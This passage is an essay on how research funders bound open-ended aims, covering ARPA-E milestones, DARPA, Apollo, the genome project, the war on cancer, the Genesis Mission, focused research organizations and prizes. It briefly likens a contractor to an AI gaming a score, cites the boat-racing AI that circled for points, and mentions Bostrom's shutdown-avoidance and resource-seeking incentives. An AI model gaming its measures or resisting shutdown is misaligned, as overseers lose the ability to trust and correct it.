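ARPA-E rarely ended projects early. The National Academies report that it ended 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. Elsewhere, the same chapter gives the number of completed projects as 234, without explaining the difference. If the 25 were among those 234, the share is about 11%.

Changes were much more common. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and this is probably an underestimate, because the agency's database did not record changes to a milestone's target or due date. Projects had real limits on time and money, but directors changed them, adding an average of half a year and $0.2 million, compared with an average award of $2.3 million.

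Directors rated projects green in 55% of quarters, yellow in 38% and red in 7%. The ratings changed from one quarter to the next as follows.

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

An ARPA-E project rated red had about a one-in-three chance of a better rating the next quarter. Some projects stayed red for several quarters, then recovered and ran to full term. A rule that ended every project after two red quarters would have stopped them. All but three of the projects that ARPA-E ended early were rated red when they ended, so missed milestones mattered greatly even though no fixed rule applied.

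Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, found that ARPA-E's directors changed projects, especially their timelines, more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. The directors sometimes added money to projects they rated well, as an optimizer might, but overall their behaviour looks closer to satisficing, in which a manager mostly leaves a project alone while it meets the standard and steps in when it doesn't.

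Projects that lost time or money were also less likely to produce short-term research outputs than uncut projects of similar final size. For instance, a project cut from $3 million to $2 million would probably have less to show than one planned at $2 million. The directors may have correctly spotted weak projects, and the cuts may also have done damage by forcing teams to drop work halfway. This comparison can't separate the two explanations. It also can't show whether a cut project would have made a discovery later, because nobody carried on with the lost part of the work.

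Goldstein and Kearney conclude that active management can make public research funding more productive if the funder also accepts high risk at the start. Their evidence covers one agency's early years. They also worked as consultants to the National Academies' review, so much of its evidence comes from the same data. The review agrees with them but doesn't independently confirm their conclusion.

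About 70% of ARPA-E's projects changed director at least once. The National Academies found no significant relationship between such a change and whether a project ended early, finished with a green rating or finished with a red one. This bears on whether research needs a single agent that follows an aim to the end, since projects did not depend on having the same person in charge throughout, at least on this internal measure.

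### When a team meets the milestones and misses the aim

Milestones work badly when a team can reach them without making the advance the funder wants. DARPA had this problem with its Strategic Computing Initiative, a large attempt to develop machine intelligence in the 1980s and early 1990s. Robert Kahn, who directed DARPA's computing office, thought computers needed to become about a thousand times more powerful before they could approach machine intelligence. His office funded better chips, parallel computers and software for machines that did not yet exist.

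One of the initiative's showpieces was an autonomous land vehicle. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) draws on Roland and Shiman's history of the initiative to explain what went wrong. The main contractor, Martin Marietta, pressed DARPA to define precise intermediate benchmarks, then found ways to reach them with as little new technology as possible. Many of the university researchers cared more about interesting vision algorithms than about making the vehicle work, and their algorithms often failed on real machines.

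Martin Marietta behaved much like an AI system that games a score. The company met the benchmarks, but these measured only a small part of what DARPA wanted. Machine intelligence was especially hard to divide into milestones because researchers had no agreed way to measure progress towards it. A vehicle could drive further or faster, for example, without researchers understanding vision any better.

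The time limit still did some good. The vision work ran in two phases, and DARPA dropped Martin Marietta after the first. The phases limited the harm from a bad choice of contractor, but they did not lead to better milestones. Work on autonomous vehicles continued at Carnegie Mellon University, where a team combined new research with practical engineering, and DARPA later returned to the subject with a prize contest, the Grand Challenge.

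Gilliam also blames a 1984 procurement law that restricted conversations between managers and possible contractors, so a manager could no longer settle informally who would do what before the contracts were written. This makes the failure weaker evidence against milestones. In another part of the initiative, which was building an assistant for fighter pilots, the manager did blame the deadline, and thought that pressure to build an early prototype had made the system less advanced than it could have been.

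A broader objection is that strict milestones push out exploratory research. Tony Tether, DARPA's director from 2001 to 2008, made more use of go/no-go milestones and ended projects that missed them. Azoulay and colleagues, citing earlier work by Fuchs and others, report that the share of DARPA's funding going to academic researchers fell by 50% in this period, although its total funding stayed constant. This fits the economist Gustavo Manso's theory that exploration needs tolerance for early failure.

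But Tether also moved the agency towards military applications, and he often made managers get a promise from one of the armed services to keep funding a project if it reached certain benchmarks. Either policy could have moved money away from universities without any change in milestones. Gilliam also gives an example of ambitious work that began under Tether: Geoff Ling's programme on prosthetic arms and brain-computer interfaces. DARPA funded less university research as it became stricter, but this doesn't show that the milestones were responsible.

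### Which aims fit the model

Azoulay and colleagues think the model suits only missions with measurable goals, including smaller goals along the way that let people track progress. They doubt that it would suit the BRAIN Initiative, a US programme to transform understanding of the human brain, because there is no practical way to measure how much of the brain scientists understand. They also exclude basic research with no practical use in view, such as high-energy physics.

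The technology should also be young. As people put in more effort, many technologies improve along an S-shaped curve, slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. DARPA-style programmes suit the beginning of the curve, when an idea exists but few people have worked on it. Finally, the model makes most sense where companies would struggle to bring a new technology to market without help. Azoulay and colleagues find such obstacles in energy and defence, and contrast them with drug development, where small companies test a drug early and larger ones then buy it.

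That contrast is a problem for ARPA-H, a newer agency for health research. The Cancer Letter's *ARPA-H would launch 1,000 drugs, Eric Lander promises NIH advisors* (2021) describes the plan presented by Lander, then the White House science adviser. President Biden had asked Congress for $6.5 billion over three years, with an initial focus on cancer, diabetes and Alzheimer's disease. The agency's director would serve a limited term, and the agency would be able to start and stop projects at short notice.

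Lander argued that some useful work is too broad for any one company and too applied or too risky for an ordinary research grant. His example was a molecular "ZIP code" system that could deliver a drug to any chosen type of cell. A company might develop a way to reach one type, but it could not collect all the benefits of a method that worked for every type. Such a system could help with many diseases, and researchers could measure progress by how much of a drug reached the right cells.

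The National Institutes of Health advisers who heard the plan asked whether deadlines would work in biology as they sometimes do in engineering, and how research on subjects such as the architecture of the genome would fit a DARPA-like timetable. Lander pointed to the COVID-19 vaccines, which scientists developed much faster than the four years many people thought necessary. But the vaccine makers had a known virus and a clear test of success. A programme to understand what causes Alzheimer's disease would have neither, so ARPA-H's model looks more promising for delivering drugs to brain cells than for working out what those drugs should do.

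### Judging an agency by rare successes

Supporters of DARPA usually point to the internet, GPS and stealth aircraft. These examples show that finite programmes can contribute to major advances, but supporters chose them after they had succeeded. Azoulay and colleagues explain that a fairer test is difficult because one great success can justify many failures, and great successes are too rare for anyone to measure their frequency before politicians have to decide on a budget.

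For example, suppose every project has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a breakthrough. An agency that completes 440 projects has a 64% chance of producing no breakthroughs. An agency half as good, with a 1 in 2,000 chance per project, has an 80% chance of producing none. A critic who sees no breakthroughs after several years has therefore learned very little about which kind of agency it is. When Azoulay and colleagues wrote in 2018, ARPA-E had no success on the scale of DARPA's most famous ones, but for the same reason this was only weak evidence that it had failed.

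Reviewers can count patents, publications and follow-on investment instead, but these measure progress towards the mission only indirectly. Elliott says DARPA would be taking too little risk if no programme failed. He also says very few fail completely, because most advance their field in some way. Both may be true, but together they make it hard to say what result would count against the agency.

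### Who holds the open-ended aim

The open-ended aim belongs to the agency rather than to each project. Physics Today's *Threatened energy research program gets high marks* reports that "transformational" should describe ARPA-E's overall mission, but that people wrongly apply it to every project. A battery team can do its job without transforming the energy system. ARPA-E had started 471 projects by the end of 2015, and it went on to design new programmes as old ones finished.

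The agency has some of the incentives that Bostrom describes, to avoid being shut down and to seek a larger budget. But Congress controls the budget, and ARPA-E's director has to defend it before Congress. DARPA also needs partners, and could not have put a fleet of stealth aircraft into service without the Air Force.

Within a programme, much depends on the judgment of the person running it. When an ARPA-E team misses a milestone, the programme director tries to find out what the team has learned. If the target was too ambitious, the director may lower, postpone or drop it. If the team reached a target easily, the director may make later ones harder. The director can therefore keep the milestones connected to the programme's aim, whereas DARPA's fixed benchmarks for Martin Marietta did not stay connected to the aim of that project.

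The same freedom lets a director keep a weak project alive, and the short term means a mistake has less effect on the director personally. Azoulay and colleagues note that a programme's failure doesn't necessarily affect the director's next job. If an AI system took over only the team's work, a person would still decide when to change the targets and when to stop. If it also took over the director's work, it would set its own limits, and somebody else would have to control its budget and be able to end the programme.

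## Apollo, the Human Genome Project and the war on cancer

DARPA and ARPA-E pursue an open-ended aim through many small programmes, but governments sometimes fund one named mission instead. American examples include the Apollo programme, which landed people on the Moon, the Human Genome Project, which sequenced human DNA, and the "war on cancer", which began with a 1971 law. Apollo and the genome project finished, while the war on cancer is still going after more than fifty years.

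| | Apollo | Human Genome Project | War on cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Land a man on the Moon and bring him back | Sequence the human genome | Conquer cancer |
| Test of success | Plain to anyone watching | Set levels of accuracy and coverage | No agreed test |
| Science at the start | Physics well understood, much engineering missing | Sequencing worked, but slowly and expensively | Basic causes mostly unknown |
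| Public cost | $25.4 billion in 1973 dollars | About $3 billion | About $1.6 billion authorized for the first three years, and roughly $7 billion a year for the National Cancer Institute now |
| Duration | 1961 to 1972, with the first landing in 1969 | 1990 to 2003 | 1971 to the present |
| Result | Six landings | About 92% of the genome, with the rest following in 2022 | Death rate down by about a third since 1991 |

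### Apollo's finish line

In May 1961, Kennedy, in *Excerpt from the ‘Special Message to the Congress on Urgent National Needs’*, asked for a national commitment to "landing a man on the moon and returning him safely to the earth" before the end of the decade. The goal specified what would count as success, so it was easy to tell whether Apollo had succeeded. NASA's *Kennedy Giving Historic Speech to Congress* (1961) dates the achievement to 20 July 1969, when Neil Armstrong stepped onto the moon's surface, although Kennedy's wording also required the crew to return safely, which they did four days later.

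Kennedy believed that the United States already had "all the resources and talents necessary". He was mostly right about the basic science. Newton's laws were good enough to plot a course to the Moon, and rockets had already carried a Soviet cosmonaut and an American astronaut into space. The engineering was still missing, and Kennedy allowed for some ignorance about it by proposing to develop liquid-fuel and solid-fuel boosters side by side until engineers were certain which was better.

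Kennedy asked for $531 million in the first year and estimated another $7 billion to $9 billion over the next five, for a package that also included weather and communications satellites. Smithsonian Magazine's *While NASA Was Landing on the Moon* gives Apollo's cost as $25.4 billion in 1973 dollars. These figures cover different work and different years, so they don't show how far Apollo went over budget, but they do show that pursuing a goal with a definite end can still take enormous resources. Kennedy warned that the programme might divert people and equipment from other important work. But NASA could not decide its own budget, and Congress began reducing it after 1966, before the first Moon landing.

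The Moon landing was also a proxy for a larger aim. Kennedy wanted the country to take "a clearly leading role in space achievement", partly to influence nations choosing between the American and Soviet systems. That aim has no upper limit, because a country can always extend its lead, but the landing was a part that NASA could complete. Afterwards the government cancelled the last few planned landings, whereas an agent trying to maximize American leadership in space would have had no reason to stop.

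### The genome project's choice of target

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion chemical letters. The public project to read it began in 1990 with a target date of 2005. In 1998 its planners moved the target up to 2003. They already had a competitor, the company Celera, led by the biologist Craig Venter.

Both teams published drafts in February 2001. According to El País's *Los dos españoles dentro del mayor proyecto de biomedicina de la historia* (2026), the public team had needed about 11 years and $3 billion to get that far, while Venter's team at Celera took barely three years and spent far less. The comparison overstates Celera's advantage, because Celera also used the public team's data.

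The public consortium declared its sequence complete in April 2003. The sequence covered about 99% of the part of the genome that contains genes, with no more than one error per 10,000 letters. That is a high standard, but it allows nearly 300,000 errors across almost 3 billion letters.

The limit to "the part that contains genes" also left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long, repetitive stretches of DNA. The machines of the time read DNA in short fragments, and when many fragments looked alike, nobody could tell where each one belonged. In 2022 the Telomere-to-Telomere consortium filled the remaining gaps using machines that read much longer fragments, adding nearly 200 million letters. That genome still had no Y chromosome, which researchers completed in 2023.

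The Human Genome Project's planners behaved like satisficers, setting a threshold that existing methods could reach and stopping when they reached it. If they had insisted on sequencing every letter, the project would have run for about another 19 years, mostly waiting for better machines. Because they stopped in 2003, biologists spent those years using a nearly complete sequence, and a different group sequenced the rest when the technology was ready.

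Most people, however, wanted more from the project than a list of letters. El País reports that around 2000 people expected cures for many diseases soon, and that the hoped-for revolution in medicine still hasn't arrived. Even the genome's basic content puzzled researchers, who found far fewer genes than they expected and wrongly dismissed more than 80% of the DNA as junk.

The Human Genome Project could be finished partly because its planners chose a measurable proxy for understanding heredity, the percentage of the genome's letters that had been sequenced. Understanding heredity is an open-ended goal, and no one can say what percentage of it biologists have achieved, so a project with that goal would still be running.

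Proxies can fail badly, as they did when DARPA's vehicle contractor met its benchmarks with as little new technology as possible. The genome project avoided this problem because its proxy was useful in itself. A sequencing team could meet the standard only by producing an accurate sequence, which other biologists could use whether or not it led to cures.

### Fifty years of the war on cancer

In his 1971 State of the Union address, President Nixon called for a concentrated effort against cancer, like those that had split the atom and taken people to the Moon. He signed the National Cancer Act that December. It authorized about $1.6 billion over three years and let the National Cancer Institute send its budget request directly to the president. Some supporters hoped for a cure by the country's bicentennial in 1976.

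The science behind the war on cancer was much less ready than the science behind Apollo. Sol Spiegelman, a cancer researcher at Columbia University, compared an all-out search for a cure to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. Researchers did not publish evidence that normal animal cells carry genes closely related to a cancer-causing virus gene until 1976. A crash programme in 1971 could fund more trials of the available drugs, but it could not schedule discoveries of that kind.

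Whether the war on cancer is going well depends on the measure. About 340,000 Americans died of cancer in 1971, and more than 600,000 now die of it each year, because the population has grown and aged. The age-adjusted death rate rose until 1991, then fell by about a third by 2023. Researchers mainly credit less smoking, earlier detection and better treatment. Laboratory research helped with all three, but people also smoke less because of taxes, warnings and bans. How much the Act contributed is uncertain, because nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

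Some parts of the war on cancer are close to finished. Doctors now cure most men with testicular cancer and most children with the most common type of childhood leukaemia. But cancer is hundreds of diseases with different causes, so curing some of them doesn't establish when the rest will be cured.

Presidents have therefore kept relaunching the war. Issues in Science and Technology's *Are Moonshots Giant Leaps of Faith?* describes President Obama's initiative to end cancer as an echo of Nixon's in many respects, and asks whether such large commitments bring proportionate benefits. In 2022 President Biden set a more precise goal of cutting the age-adjusted cancer death rate by at least half within 25 years. The country can check in 2047 whether it has met that goal. But a country that had halved its cancer death rate would surely want to halve it again, so the goal is only a milestone in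 the war.

### Nelson's argument in "The Moon and the Ghetto"

Apollo had many critics at the time. Smithsonian Magazine describes an event in Harlem where the audience booed when they heard that the lunar module had landed. The civil rights leader Ralph Abernathy and others argued that the money would have done more good if it had been spent on fighting poverty.

In his 1977 book *The Moon and the Ghetto*, the economist Richard Nelson asked, in Yaqub's (2015) restatement, why a country that could send people to the Moon could not do more for the residents of its poorest neighbourhoods. Nelson thought a lack of political will was only part of the explanation. The Moon landing was a technical problem with a precise goal, and engineers largely knew how to work on it. With poverty or failing schools, people disagree about the goal, many organizations have to change what they do, and nobody has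 reliable know-how to spend the money on.

Nelson (2011), in *The Moon and the Ghetto revisited*, contrasts great advances in preventing and curing disease with very little progress in how people educate children. He and Daniel Sarewitz had made a similar contrast in a 2008 article in *Nature*. As Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, explains, they compared childhood vaccination with teaching children to read, two subjects with plenty of research behind them but very different results. Their rules for when a technology is likely to solve a problem are, in paraphrase:

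1. The technology itself contains most of the cause and effect that links the problem to its solution.
2. People can judge the results by fairly clear and uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research improves a standard technical core that already exists.

A vaccine works in much the same way whichever nurse gives it, but how well a reading method works depends on the teacher, the class and the child's home. A method that succeeds in one school may therefore fail in the next. Better research on reading can't remove that dependence by itself.

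Apollo satisfies all three rules. So does the genome project, because biologists had been sequencing DNA since the 1970s and mainly needed to do it faster and more cheaply. The 1971 goal of a general cure for cancer fails at least the rules about cause and effect and about an existing technical core. So far, these cases support Nelson's argument.

Missions are easy to sort correctly once we know their outcomes, though. Spiegelman's objection is better evidence than the sorting, because he made it before the results were in and for much the reason Nelson's argument would suggest.

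The genome project also shows that planners can get from one kind of problem to the other by picking out a part they can finish. They went from "understand heredity", which resembles the ghetto in Nelson's title, to "sequence the DNA", which resembles the Moon. Similarly, within cancer, a vaccine against the virus that causes most cervical cancer passes all three of the rules that a general cure for cancer fails.

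Using a measurable proxy doesn't work for every difficult problem. Test scores are an obvious proxy for education, but a school can raise them by drilling children on the test, and the higher scores are then worth little on their own. A usable proxy has to be both measurable and valuable, and some problems may not have one. Even a good proxy leaves the original question for others to answer, as the Human Genome Project left others to work out the causes of disease.

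### Where the Genesis Mission fits

In November 2025, President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort to speed up research with AI. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reports that members of the administration compared its scale to Apollo and the Manhattan Project. The executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Department of Energy to connect government data, supercomputers and automated laboratories in one platform. It also calls for AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research.

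The mission's headline aim is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science and the mission's leader, applies this aim to the roughly $1 trillion the country spends on R&D each year, according to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*.

Like Kennedy's goal, this has a number and a deadline, but it has no unit of measurement. Papers are easy to count, but researchers can publish more of them without discovering more. New drugs matter more, but they take so long to develop that a ten-year count would mostly reflect work from before the mission. AI would probably also speed up some research without Genesis, and that contribution would be hard to subtract. According to MeriTalk, Gil and the directors of two national laboratories declined to define success by any single moonshot.

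The order also required a list of at least 20 national challenges. In early 2026 the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* named 26, from fusion power to digitizing old nuclear records. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the think tank IFP, objected that "the Manhattan Project had one goal, not 26" and recommended a handful of priorities with measurable outcomes. The government instead later expanded the list to 33 challenges, with contributions from more than 15 agencies, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*.

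A few of these have checkable targets. The nuclear energy challenge aims to deploy reactors at least twice as fast and cut operating costs by more than half. The electricity grid challenge aims to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster and improve cost and reliability by at least 10%. The closest match to Apollo is probably a related initiative, Quantum Genesis, which IFP quotes as promising the first "scientifically relevant, fault-tolerant quantum computer". Engineers would still have to agree on what counts as scientifically relevant, but they could then judge whether the machine met the goal.

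The health challenges are closer to the war on cancer. One is to find the root causes of chronic disease, including obesity, diabetes and autism, and it has no numerical target or date. Another is to unlock cures for childhood cancer, which the department describes as hundreds of rare and distinct diseases. The department expects to save thousands of children but doesn't say by when. The drug development challenge falls in between. Its goal of halving development time in ten years is measurable, but faster computers don't make patients in a trial respond sooner.

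El Español's *Innovar en lo inimaginable o morir* (2026), an opinion column about a presidential report on science, says the government is supposed to choose problems with large search spaces, enough data and clear measures of progress. These criteria are close to Nelson and Sarewitz's advice. The search for the root causes of chronic disease fits them poorly, since the department itself says that nobody has yet brought the necessary evidence together on a large scale.

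Other projects follow the genome project's approach. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) includes an award to expand a database of RNA structures five-fold. RNA is a molecule related to DNA that cells use to make proteins, among other things. The project's larger goal, engineering hardier crops and useful microbes, has no natural end. But anyone can count the structures in the database, and other scientists can use them even if the work on crops falls short.

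In its first year, Genesis received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects, but it has produced few results to judge. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports commitments of more than $5 billion from federal agencies and $2.5 billion from industry, much of it in computing and access to AI models. Both houses of Congress had rejected a request for a $1.2 billion AI and quantum office at the department, and by late November 2026 Congress had not settled the mission's funding for 2027. Gil said a shortage of money was limiting the mission. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, notes that Gil also disputed reports that his office was diverting other research funds to the mission, a risk much like the one Kennedy had raised about Apollo.

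Gil calls Genesis a "decade-long endeavor", but the executive order sets no end date. It does set short deadlines, such as 270 days to try to demonstrate the platform on at least one challenge. It also requires the energy secretary to update the list of challenges every year, so the mission can continue as long as there are new challenges to add. Officials who depend on Congress for money remain responsible for the open-ended aim of doubling American science, and the order does not assign any AI agent to pursue that aim on its own.

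## Focused research organizations and inducement prizes

The Human Genome Project turned an open-ended aim into a finite job by choosing one product that other scientists could use. Funders can do the same on a smaller scale by paying for a focused research organization (FRO), a temporary nonprofit that builds one tool or dataset. They can also offer an inducement prize, a reward announced in advance for whoever reaches a stated result.

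### Nonprofits with one thing to build

According to MIT, the idea for FROs began with a group of scientists who mostly worked on brain mapping in Ed Boyden's laboratory there. *Unblock research bottlenecks with non-profit start-ups*, a 2022 comment in *Nature* by Marblestone, Gamick and colleagues, argued for FROs on the grounds that universities, investors and government laboratories tend to pass over certain mid-sized projects. The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that supports the model, blames incentives. Academic careers don't reward large engineering teams or work that may not produce papers, and companies can't make money from a tool anyone can use for free.

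DNA sequencing shows how valuable such a tool can be. In *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward*, Marblestone and Gamick write that the cost of reading a million DNA letters fell from over $5,000 to less than a cent in two decades. Biologists found many uses for cheap sequencing that its developers had not foreseen. In 2021, Marblestone and Gamick founded Convergent Research to launch organizations that might make similar advances in other tools.

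The *Nature* comment proposed budgets of $20 million to $100 million over about five years, with predefined milestones such as a tenfold improvement in a measuring system's resolution. When Convergent launched its first FROs, it looked for projects that 10 to 30 full-time staff could finish in three to seven years for $20 million to $50 million. One of these FROs, E11 Bio, is building an imaging system meant to make mapping the brain's wiring a hundred times cheaper. That is a fixed target, even though neuroscientists could always map more brains.

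Another focused research organization, the Parallel Squared Technology Institute, works on proteomics, the large-scale measurement of the proteins in a sample. It has already developed a method that can measure 27 samples in a single run of a mass spectrometer. These machines are expensive, and samples have to queue for them. The method gives nine samples chemical labels of different mass, so that the machine can tell them apart, and sends three such batches through at staggered times.

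Marblestone and Gamick describe this as a nearly 30-fold increase in the number of samples that can run in parallel. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling Team Science is the Important Experiment We Need* (2026) makes the stronger claim that it cuts the cost of proteomics 27-fold. Each sample still has to be prepared and labeled, so the cost would fall 27-fold only if machine time were the whole expense. The institute now works with academic groups and contract research companies, but it is too early to know whether faster proteomics will lead to better treatments.

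Schmidt Futures (2023), a philanthropic organization, and the investor Ken Griffin committed $50 million to launch two FROs, hoping to transform drug discovery and the ability to cure diseases such as Alzheimer's. The funders' aim is open-ended, but a team that builds a measuring method can finish its job even if no patient gets better.

Convergent's experience also shows how hard it is to specify even a well-chosen project in advance. Many early proposals copied DARPA's practice of writing numerical goals into contracts, but Marblestone and Gamick found that teams often could not tell years ahead what the right milestones would be. They now recommend a fixed long-term goal and near-term goals that the team revises several times a year. At go/no-go points, the team checks whether the project's basic premise still holds and may abandon the project early. ARPA-E's directors had already reached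 much the same conclusion.

An FRO is therefore only partly specified in advance. Its budget and lifetime are limited, but somebody has to judge at each revision whether the new goals still serve the original purpose. Convergent does some of this judging itself by sitting on the FROs' boards and holding teams to the most critical milestones.

Each FRO is also supposed to plan from the start who will take over its work, whether a foundation, a government body, a company or a bigger research project, much as the Air Force took over stealth aircraft from DARPA. The first FROs were only reaching that stage in 2025, so nearly all the evidence about the model comes from its founders and supporters. The Federation of American Scientists credits FROs with the largest map yet of which drugs act on which biological targets. The map is a substantial product, but it doesn't show what university laboratories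 would have made with the same money.

### From Tech Labs to X-Labs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is now trying a similar model with far more money. It introduced the initiative as Tech Labs in December 2025. The American Institute of Physics reported that NSF expected to select teams in the first half of 2026, but the agency did not meet that schedule. In May 2026, NSF renamed the initiative X-Labs, announced $1.5 billion for it over ten years, and invited the first proposals, on scientific instruments and quantum systems.

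R&D World's *NSF's $1.5 billion X-Labs initiative promises flexibility but leaves key questions unanswered* describes how the money will arrive in stages.

| Stage | Length | Funding for each team |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 0, planning | 9 months, due to start in December 2026 | Up to $1.5 million |
| Phase 1, after a go/no-go selection | 24 to 36 months | $10 million to $50 million a year |
| Phase 2, after another selection | 24 to 36 months | $10 million to $50 million a year |

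A team that gets through every stage could receive from about $40 million to $300 million. At the top figure, the whole $1.5 billion would fund only five teams.

NSF added three more topics to X-Labs in September. One is AI for physical systems such as robots, with proposals due in January 2027. As of late November 2026, NSF had not listed any selected teams on the initiative's page, so X-Labs has no research results yet.

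NSF will pay robotics teams only for documented progress against verifiable exit criteria, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Opens X-Labs AI for Physical Systems Proposal Call*. This sounds like the rigid approach that Convergent gave up, but teams write their own milestone plans during Phase 0, after working on the problem for some months, which should help. It would help more if they knew how NSF will judge those plans, but the agency had not yet written the Phase 1 criteria when R&D World reported on the programme in mid-2026.

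NSF's X-Labs initiative has critics. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Pierre Azoulay, who has described the limits of the DARPA model, has written sceptically in *Science* about using government money to scale up independent laboratories. Other critics fear that universities will lose funding or that the independent teams won't answer to the public. On funding, the federation replies that X-Labs amounts to roughly 2% of NSF's research budget and uses money that already belonged to the directorate running it.

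### Harrison and the Longitude Prize

With a prize, the sponsor doesn't have to choose a team. In 1714 the British Parliament offered up to £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude, its position east or west. To win the full amount, a method had to be accurate to within half a degree, or 30 nautical miles at the equator, on a voyage from Britain to the West Indies. It also had to prove "practicable and useful at sea".

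One possible way to find longitude at sea was to carry a clock that kept the time of a known place and compare it with local time on the ship. The Earth turns 15 degrees an hour, so half a degree corresponds to two minutes. To stay within half a degree on a six-week voyage, the clock could gain or lose no more than about three seconds a day. Clocks of the period could not do this on a rolling ship, and many astronomers expected the solution to be an astronomical method instead.

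John Harrison, a self-taught clockmaker, spent decades on the problem and eventually built a large watch now known as H4. On a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, it was about five seconds out after correcting for its usual daily drift. The Board of Longitude, which judged the prize, thought this might be luck and was unsure of Jamaica's exact longitude, so it wanted another trial. On the way to Barbados in 1764, the watch was 39 seconds out, an error of less than ten nautical miles, or a third of what the rules allowed.

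The Board then accepted that the watch was accurate but doubted that it was useful, since only Harrison knew how to make one and the navy would need many. In 1765 Parliament made half the prize depend on Harrison explaining the mechanism and half on other people being able to copy it. Harrison believed that the judges had changed the rules after he had won, and it added to his grievance that one of them, Nevil Maskelyne, favoured a rival method based on the position of the moon. Harrison received the first half, less earlier advances, and in 1773, after he appealed to the king, Parliament voted him another £8,750. Nobody won the full prize under the official procedure.

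Harrison and the Board both had fair complaints. The half-degree test measured accuracy, but one accurate watch would not keep a whole fleet from running aground. The clause about usefulness protected the larger aim of making navigation safer across the fleet, but it also left the judges to decide what "useful" meant after Harrison had done most of the work.

### The Grand Challenge and the Netflix Prize

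The results of DARPA's Grand Challenge were harder to dispute. In March 2004 the agency offered $1 million for the fastest driverless vehicle to complete a desert course of about 142 miles within ten hours. None of the 15 finalists finished, and the best vehicle traveled a little over seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and ran the race again in October 2005 over 132 miles. Five vehicles finished, four of them within the time limit, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours.

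The race gave entrants no credit for a good demonstration on an easy road, unlike the benchmarks Martin Marietta had met for DARPA. But entrants could still ignore anything that wasn't on the course, and the desert had no oncoming traffic, junctions or pedestrians, so DARPA held another race in 2007 in a mock city with traffic rules.

Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team that won the race in 2005, went on to start Google's self-driving car project. Its successor, Waymo, opened a driverless taxi service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, after about fifteen more years of work. The contest was meant to help meet Congress's goal that a third of the army's ground combat vehicles operate without crews by 2015, but the army fell far short.

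The Netflix Prize, by contrast, met its numerical target precisely and had a disappointing sequel. In 2006 the company, which then mostly rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% better than its own. It measured error as

RMSE = √[(1/n) · Σ(predicted rating − actual rating)²],

where n is the number of ratings in a hidden test set. Netflix's program scored 0.9525. In 2009 a combined team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos scored 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06%. Another team achieved the same result but submitted it about 20 minutes later and got nothing.

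Netflix never put the complete winning system into service. Two of its engineers, Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work, though the company did use two methods from an earlier stage of the contest. The winners had blended hundreds of separate predictions to gain the last few hundredths of a star, and the rules did not reward making the result easy to run. Customers had also begun to watch films online, where Netflix could see what they chose and whether they finished it. The company wanted people to find something to watch and keep subscribing, and predicting a rating out of five had become a worse proxy for that.

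This is a harmless version of the problem with the boat-racing AI that went in circles to collect points. The entrants did nothing wrong and had no wish to take anything from Netflix. They improved their scores as far as the prize rewarded, but beyond a certain point the score had little to do with Netflix's aim.

### A century of farm prizes

Famous prizes are poor evidence about prizes in general, just as stealth aircraft are poor evidence about DARPA, because both are known for having succeeded. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012) examines a much longer run of ordinary prizes, awarded at the Royal Agricultural Society of England's annual competitions for farm machinery and other inventions between 1839 and 1939.

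A simple count of patents in the prize categories would be misleading. If the society had offered prizes for steam ploughs because many inventors were already working on them, patents for steam ploughs would have risen even without a prize. For part of the period, though, the society chose its categories by strict rotation, regardless of existing interest. This makes it easier to separate the effect of the prizes from that interest.

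Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas found that prizes drew in many more competitors. The prizes also affected the quality of patents at the time, especially under the rotation scheme, and the researchers concluded that they did more than move inventors from one subject to another. Medals mattered more than money, perhaps because manufacturers could advertise them.

The society's judges could take a reaper into a field and see how well it cut. The findings are good evidence that prizes can encourage inventions that can be tested this way, but they provide little evidence about research in which nobody knows what to test.

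### CASP and AlphaFold

Biologists have run one of the most successful fixed tests in science, a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), without offering a large reward. Every two years since 1994, teams have tried to predict the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller units called amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Working out a shape in the laboratory can take months or years, but CASP teams must predict it from the amino acid sequence alone.

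The organizers use proteins whose shapes experimenters have recently worked out, or soon will, but have not published, so nobody can look up the answers. GDT, one of the main scores, averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (ten-millionths of a millimetre) of their true positions. If 70%, 90%, 97% and 99% of the amino acids fall within those distances, the prediction scores 89. John Moult, who co-founded the contest, regarded a score of around 90 as roughly comparable with laboratory methods.

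Progress in predicting protein structures was slow for years. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold came first in the CASP prediction contest in 2018, and a redesigned version reached a median score of 92.4 out of 100 in 2020. The organizers said the problem was largely solved for single protein chains. DeepMind and a European partner later released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

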